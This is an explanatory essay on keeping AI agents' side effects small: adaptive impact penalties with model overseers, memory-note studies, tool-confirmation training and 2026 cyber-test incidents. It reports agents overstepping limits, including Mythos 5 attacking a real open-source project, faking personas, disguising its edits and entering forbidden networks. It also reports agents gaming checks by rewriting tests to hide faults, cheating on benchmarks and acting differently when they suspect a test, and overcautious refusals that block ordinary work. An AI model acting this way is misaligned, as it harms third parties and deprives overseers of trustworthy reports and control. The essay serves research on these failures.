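The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the agent meets. But it requires a harmless baseline, an accurate report of each loss, and at least one overseer that scores every other action differently from the baseline. If all the overseers score a harmful action the same as the baseline, Δ is zero and no weight can prevent that action. Errors that average out to zero and delays of limited length do little harm in the long run, but a steady bias is worse. If an agent could hide its violations, λ would keep falling while the damage continued.

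### The software test

Overman and Bayati tried the method on 300 reported bugs in open-source software, taken from SWE-bench Lite. For each bug, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes, using up to 4, 8 or 12 rounds of work. Half the time, it received a secret instruction to hide a security flaw in the longest fix. The shortest fix was the baseline, and U rose with the number of rounds.

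Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each repair. Each copy saw only the reported fault, the proposed change and four files picked at random from the project. It had to flag anything suspicious, but nobody told it what kinds of flaw to expect.

| Method | Repairs with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the shortest repair | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
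| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the longest repair | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rate stayed close to the target, as the theorem predicts. It also stayed close when GPT-5.4 was the agent and smaller models from the same family were the overseers. With a target of 5%, the rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten. When Overman and Bayati suddenly raised the share of sabotaged repairs from 20% to 80%, the rate stayed near 6%, while the rate for a system based on majority votes rose to 18%.

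But the method would keep to its target even if the overseers knew very little, because the reported losses control λ. Better overseers should increase the number of problems solved at the same rate of planted flaws. Overman and Bayati don't compare their overseers with a weighted coin that chooses between the longest and the shortest repair, but doing so shows roughly how much the overseers contributed. If the coin picks the longest repair 9% of the time, about 5% of the repairs will contain planted flaws and about 13.5% of the problems will be solved. The overseers raised that to 14.3%, which is two or three more problems out of 300. At a flaw rate of 21%, the coin would solve about 18.5%, compared with 19.7% with the overseers.

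In an earlier, simpler version of the test, the agent had a sabotaged repair available about 30% of the time and always had two harmless alternatives to the baseline. With a 5% target, the system blocked 79% of the sabotage, but it fell back on the baseline for 66% of all problems. The penalty evidently rejected many harmless repairs too.

The overseers did better in text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels each choice for harms such as deception and theft. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, each assigned a different concern such as honesty or fairness, judged the moves of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Pendragon Rising*, the unrestrained agent committed violations on 30% of its moves and earned 435 points, while always choosing the least harmful move earned 250. With a target violation rate of 10%, the agent committed violations on 8.2% of its moves and earned 332 points.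 In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward, though scores varied considerably between runs.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method directly with attainable utility preservation, using a grid where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Here the overseers were real value functions, one for each of eight species. At nearly the same violation rate, the agent with a self-adjusting penalty weight earned 70 points and the agent with a fixed weight earned 62. In sample runs, the self-adjusting agent harmed 61 animals in summer, compared with 88 for the fixed one, but 55 in winter, compared with 19, because its penalty weight had dropped.

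Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since the agent also explored much more of the grid in winter. But it shows that the controller lets the agent use up whatever risk the target allows. Each safe action lowers λ, until the agent eventually takes a risk that goes wrong. In the software test, λ cannot fall below zero, but the general algorithm has no such floor. After a long safe period, λ could therefore become negative, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline.

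An allowance is reasonable for faults that people can find and repair, but it makes little sense for an irreversible disaster, because λ rises only after the loss. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside other monitoring.

### Where the human judgement went

Nearly everything that goes into Δ depends on human values, although the formula itself contains none. The reviewers in the software test learned what "suspicious" code looks like from human writing. In the games, the designers chose which virtues to watch, and human annotators had defined the categories of harm. Even the grid with animals has a list of species to protect.

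People also decide what counts as a loss. In the games, their judgement sets the baseline too, because the default move is the one with the fewest labelled violations. If a designer defined violations wrongly, the system would keep the wrong events rare. In the chemical plant example from the 2021 review by Lindner and colleagues, if oxygen were listed as a violation and toxic waste were not, λ would fall each time the plant poisoned the river.

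The 2026 method is closer to the view that an AI can learn what people mean by low impact than to a larger version of the random goal in SafeLife. It adds a controller to limit how often the learned judgement fails. This supports Armstrong's claim that a measure needs partial preferences. It also suggests that some of those preferences have become easy to supply, since a short prompt to a small language model now does work that Armstrong expected to be much harder than finding the formula.

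### What might change with a stronger agent

The worlds in these experiments grew from dozens of states to billions, and then to real software projects, but no single measure was tested at every scale. Relative reachability was tested only in the small grids. Attainable utility was tested in SafeLife with one learned goal instead of many random ones, and the software test kept only the form of its formula. These experiments show that designers can keep finding something to put into that formula as the worlds get larger.

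The agents also put very little optimisation pressure on the penalties. In the software test, the system chose the best of three repairs, and in the games it chose from about five moves. The argument from strong optimisation concerns a search through millions of plans, where the top-ranked plan can be one of the rare ones that the measure scores wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was stronger than its reviewers and had instructions to sabotage the code, but it didn't train against the reviewers or search for repairs that would get the lowest penalty. None of these experiments tested a penalty on an agent much more capable than the penalty's designers.

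More capable agents could do better in some ways. Turner and colleagues found that more complicated auxiliary goals were harder to learn and usually led to more side effects, so a better learner might make better use of those goals. Some navigation agents in SafeLife failed because they couldn't find their way round an obstacle.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Wainwright and Eckersley's unpenalised agents caused 30 to 50% fewer side effects as they first learned their tasks, but further gains in skill didn't make them any safer. Lindner and colleagues argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that better prediction makes the penalty harder to use, because the agent foresees that even its ordinary movements will alter the weather. They don't recommend limiting the agent's ability to predict, because it needs this to avoid side effects.

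SafeLife could test one of the older worries about capable agents, that they might build something that keeps working after they leave, as Armstrong's robot did with its helper. The Game of Life allows patterns that travel on their own and patterns that produce others endlessly, so a clever enough agent might build such a thing. Wainwright and Eckersley expected less clever agents to manage only simple, stable shapes, and their own agents completed about half of the building task.

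## Whether learned restraint holds in capable agents

Developers of language-model agents mostly rely on training and plain-language instructions, rather than impact penalties, to keep side effects small. These agents can now delete files, pay bills and publish code, so researchers can check whether restraint learned in familiar situations holds in new ones.

When an agent does something its users object to, the cause matters. Suppose an agent told to free up disk space deletes a folder containing the only copies of a family's wedding photographs. It may have lacked the relevant concept and not known that people mind losing photographs more than old drafts. It may have had the concept but not applied it because it never opened the folder. Or it may have seen the photographs, expected the family to be upset, and deleted them anyway because it needed the space.

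More examples of what people value might teach an agent a concept it lacks, and a habit of checking might help an agent that never opens the folder. Neither would help much if the agent already recognizes that the family will mind but puts the task first. To find the cause, a researcher can ask the agent in a separate conversation whether the family would mind, then read its reasoning from the original session. That reasoning may omit what determined the agent's choice, so any diagnosis is tentative.

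### Permission to stop asking

Many agents now keep notes about their users between sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless notes could lead to harmful actions later. An agent started one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

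Liang and colleagues loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task. A language model gave the chores a median stakes rating of 2 out of 10 and the new tasks a median of 9. In 200 of the new scenarios, the agent could find a good reason to consult the user if it looked. For example, in one batch of disability assessments, a blind man's status was wrongly marked as unconfirmed because the request for evidence was sent in a format he couldn't read. The agent could message the user, and its instructions were to be careful with irreversible actions and check when warranted.

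The table shows how often five of Anthropic's Claude models acted without asking.

| Model | Everyday tasks, no note | Everyday tasks, with note | Coding tasks, no note | Coding tasks, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79% | 0.6% | 81% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 58% | 0.4% | 49% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 39% | 5.5% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16% | 1.3% | 15% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 5.0% |

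Without a note, four of the five agents almost always asked, so most of them clearly had the concept. The note stopped them from applying it, even though they were still instructed to be careful.

Another 100 scenarios strengthen this diagnosis. Nobody was available to ask in these, but the agent could run an optional, slower check, such as recalculating a figure from the original records. The user had waived questions but said nothing about checks. Even so, with a note, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check and acted in about two-thirds of episodes or more, and Opus 4.7 did so in at least a third. An agent that skips the check never finds the problem, so it can't have weighed the problem against the task. The 200 scenarios with a user available are harder to classify, because an agent might have noticed the reason to ask and decided the user didn't want to hear about it.

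The notes do not show that the agents were obeying the user, because the agents wrote them and made the permission broader than the user did. One note read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". On a scale from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions affecting other people, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. OpenAI's rule that every agreed scope must have a time limit is meant to prevent this kind of broadening.

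Better notes would not be enough, because the agents stretched the permission when they acted on it as well as when they wrote it down. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of episodes even when they received the raw transcript of the chore, which showed exactly what the user had been talking about. Notes with a fairly narrow scope led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones, at 79% compared with 86%.

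A similar thing happened with software tests, small programs that check whether other code works. The agents first repaired tests that were out of date. Liang and colleagues then gave them correct tests that had caught faulty code, including a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The right response was to leave the test alone and report the fault. With notes from the earlier repairs, the five models hid this fault in 33 of 60 attempts, usually by rewriting the test to expect the wrong answer. Without notes, they hid it in none of 15 attempts.

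Across all 50 cases, Sonnet 5 hid faults in 3% of attempts without memory, 82% with its notes, and less than 1% with raw transcripts of the same repairs. It could evidently tell a bad test from bad code, but its note replaced that judgement with a rule to update the test.

More capable models were not reliably safer. On a benchmark where an agent can pass the tests only by cheating, notes raised Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate by 4 percentage points, Opus 4.8's from 29% to 74%, and that of Fable 5, the strongest model, from 18% to 19%. These figures count runs that reached a message limit as honest. Among the runs that finished, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%.

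Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes scenarios to expose this weakness, and most of their models came from one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69 to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes also made unsafe actions more common. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often people will encounter this failure in ordinary use.

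### Warnings and plain facts

An agent may also overlook a risk because nobody has labelled it as one. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) gave agents seven document tasks involving a litigation hold, a restriction on documents that a legal case may need. The document contained either an explicit warning about the hold or a plain factual description of it. In both versions, the agent should have refrained from the main action, such as distributing the document.

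DeepSeek V4 Pro refrained in all seven cases when given the warning and in none when given the plain facts. GPT-5.4, which did each task three times, refrained 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with the facts. Gemini 3 Flash refrained in three cases (43%) with the warning and one (14%) with the facts.

With only seven cases, the difference was statistically significant for DeepSeek alone. It was also inconsistent when Xiao repeated the comparison with publishing tasks. DeepSeek showed no difference there, and Gemini refrained slightly more often with the plain facts. Still, the first result suggests that an agent could pass a test of restraint by reacting to words like "urgent" and "compliance" in the scenarios.

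DeepSeek may have understood litigation holds but failed to connect the facts with its task, or it may not have known what a hold forbids. Asking it separately to explain the hold would help distinguish these explanations. In one case, an agent read the facts and distributed the document anyway, which could also mean that it was concerned but put the task first.

### A habit attached to familiar tools

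Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to teach restraint directly. They built a simulated office in which each tool is labelled as only reading information, making changes the agent can correct later, or making changes nobody can undo. Sending an email belongs to the last group because the recipients will have read it, even though the only physical change is a new message in the mailbox. The labels therefore already include a judgement about what matters to people.

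Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had instructions to get confirmation before any irreversible action. Before training, it took 94 such actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. It asked before most deletions but rarely before sending an email or moving a meeting. After training on examples of good conduct, it took no irreversible actions without asking and solved 99% of the tasks.

Kovalenko and Redchych then moved the agent to a simulated online shop with 17 unfamiliar tools. The same instructions applied, and the irreversible actions now included paying, cancelling orders and requesting refunds. The table gives the results for 547 shop tasks.

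| Training | Tasks solved | Irreversible actions without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7 |
| Office tasks and public examples | 79% | 37 |
| Same, with stock refusals removed | 83% | 24 |
| Also shows each tool's effect and varies tool names | 84% | 19 |
| Also teaches it to decline if the tool is missing | 78% | 42 |
| Also teaches it to decline if the tools don't fit | 74% | 64 |

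The trained agents were mostly better shopping assistants, but worse at asking before they spent money. Kovalenko and Redchych think this happened because the agents had learned to associate confirming with the names of office tools. The agents couldn't see the effect labels during most of the training, so they had no direct way to learn that the confirmed actions were all labeled "irreversible". Showing them the labels and varying some of the names helped only slightly.

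Of these cases, this one is the closest to a missing concept, and it resembles Armstrong's problem with "grue". "Confirm before irreversible actions" and "confirm before using these particular office tools" fit the training examples equally well. But before the office training, the model already had a fairly general tendency to ask before purchases, and the training weakened it. After the same training, three other small models went from one or two unconfirmed actions in the shop to 45, 6 and 39.

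These models have roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn the general rule from the same examples. But larger models can still misjudge scope. While the small agents didn't apply the caution they had learned in the office to the shop, the much larger models in *The Memory Trap* readily extended permission from a to-do file to a payment.

### The British cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models by asking them to retrieve protected data from simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of one such test with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations on the live internet without the testers' approval. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

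In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not specifically told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the open internet, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. Mistakes in some task descriptions also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed for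 the intended solution.

Mythos 5 did not always obey explicit limits either. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the solution off-limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A sensible person might have suspected a mistake, but would have asked before breaking the rule.

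AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. Drawing on AISI's findings, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 kept attacking after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often said yes and then continued. This is the clearest case here of a task overriding a concept. It also fits Anthropic's system card for the model, which describes occasional reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. When Anthropic examined the model's internal workings, the results suggested that it was aware at the time that such actions were transgressive.

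Part of the behaviour has a different explanation, since AISI found that the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. An agent that sincerely believes this fails to apply its concept of harm because it thinks there is nobody to harm. But the model kept this belief despite repeated evidence against it, and the belief was convenient for finishing the task, so the goal of finishing may have influenced what the model believed.

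XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made agents less likely to attack, but that they almost never stopped an attack already under way. An agent that is already deceiving someone can treat the next lie as a small addition to the plan, in which case checking for harm only at the end would be too late.

### Other incidents in 2026

In four earlier incidents at Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations built by an outside partner. The incidents began with a false belief that the testers had given the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the models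 were also running without their usual cyber safeguards.

An agent that attacks a computer it has good reason to consider simulated doesn't necessarily lack restraint. Its response to evidence that the computer is real is more revealing. According to Anthropic's first account of three of the incidents, from July, an older model in some cases continued after seeing signs that it was on the open internet, while the latest model stopped once it recognised this.

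Kumari also mentions similar incidents involving Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI-linked evaluations on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. These incidents exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. Such weaknesses explain how an agent can reach a real system, but they don't show whether it knew the system was off-limits.

### Runs that stayed within bounds

Most of AISI's runs went as intended, with agents staying within bounds in 112 of 122. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Those five averaged about nine runs each, which is too few to rule out a moderate problem. A model that went out of bounds in 5% of its runs would still have about a 63% chance of getting through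 nine without doing so. (This calculation is not AISI's.)

After finding a fourth incident of its own, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is good evidence that such severe incidents were rare in Anthropic's records, although an earlier search had missed one and this search did not cover AISI's tests. But most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so few of the agents had a chance to attack anyone outside. A more useful figure than four in 481 million would be the share of agents that went out of bounds when doing so would have helped them finish a difficult task.

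### Too much caution

Restraint can also fail by stopping useful work. Kovalenko and Redchych taught another small model, Falcon3-3B, to decline office requests when it didn't have the right tool. In the shop, its tool calls then fell from 6.2 per task to 0.01, and it solved 17% of the tasks instead of 35%. It made no unsafe changes there because it hardly acted, much like an AI with an enormous penalty weight. A different training method cut Qwen3-4B's unconfirmed actions in the shop to 5, but the model solved only 67% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a version given the same amount of further training on good examples alone.

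Memory can push agents towards caution as well as away from it. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, users described being hurt by feedback that had failed to point out their mistakes. With notes from those conversations in memory, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The model could recognise sound arguments, but it treated one person's request for rigour as a reason to doubt arguments in general.

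A filter outside the agent can be overcautious too. When Liang and colleagues asked Fable 5 to look into failing tests, an ordinary software maintenance task, its safety classifier ended 47% of the sessions with a refusal, even without any notes. Refused sessions counted as not hiding a fault, so they also made the agent look more careful. With notes, Fable 5 hid 5.3% of the faults overall, but 8.7% in the sessions that the classifier didn't stop.

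Users sometimes do want an agent to act without confirmation. Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 32% of tasks where a user asked it to cancel a meeting and said there was no need to ask, compared with at least 96% after training. Going ahead was correct in those tasks, but in *The Memory Trap*, agents acted unsafely when they applied a very similar remark to other work. Always asking more or less often would improve one result and worsen the other, so the agent has to work out what the user's permission covers.

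### Whether the concepts generalise

Shah and Byrnes expected an AI to learn ordinary human norms well enough to behave like a careful assistant. The agents without notes in *The Memory Trap* largely did this, including on everyday matters such as immigration and housing, and nobody had to write a formula for a harmful side effect. This is evidence against the idea that powerful AIs will fail mainly because they don't understand what people object to.

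But the same learned restraint can hold in one setting and fail in another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 make an unusually good comparison because they appear to share an underlying model. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the later pair, like earlier versions, is one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was the most careful model in *The Memory Trap*, taking unsafe actions in only about 5% of episodes even with a misleading note, but Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble in AISI's tests.

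The difference can't come from the agent's basic knowledge of what people object to, because both versions learned the same things. Safeguards explain some of it, since AISI had switched off filters that would have blocked many of the attacks. The tasks also put very different pressure on the agent. In *The Memory Trap*, the agent could finish its work safely by sending one message or running one check, while many of AISI's agents had failed to solve a hard problem by permitted means. They then searched further and reached options they hadn't needed before, which is a practical form of the context change Yudkowsky warned about.

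Better training may make the concepts hold up in more situations. Anthropic restarted the most serious AISI run from a point before the attack on the open-source project. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Every replay began after an earlier failure had already led Mythos 5 towards that project, so the 83% is not the chance that it attacks someone in an ordinary session. The comparison between models is still informative because they all started from the same situation.

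Both Anthropic and AISI found far less of this behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. According to Kumari, AISI also saw models other than Mythos 5 carry out unauthorised attacks, in simulated tests, on code that other software depends on.

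AISI's doubt became harder to dismiss in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had added a test of whether the model would publish harmful software packages, and it still rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. But in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

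Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or in which direction. That awareness might make the model more careful, or it might make harmful actions seem acceptable because nobody real would suffer. Mythos 5 often reasoned in the second way in the AISI runs. A model that holds back only when it suspects a test could get the same audit results as one that holds back because people would be hurt. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare a model's behaviour in the same situation with and without that suspicion.
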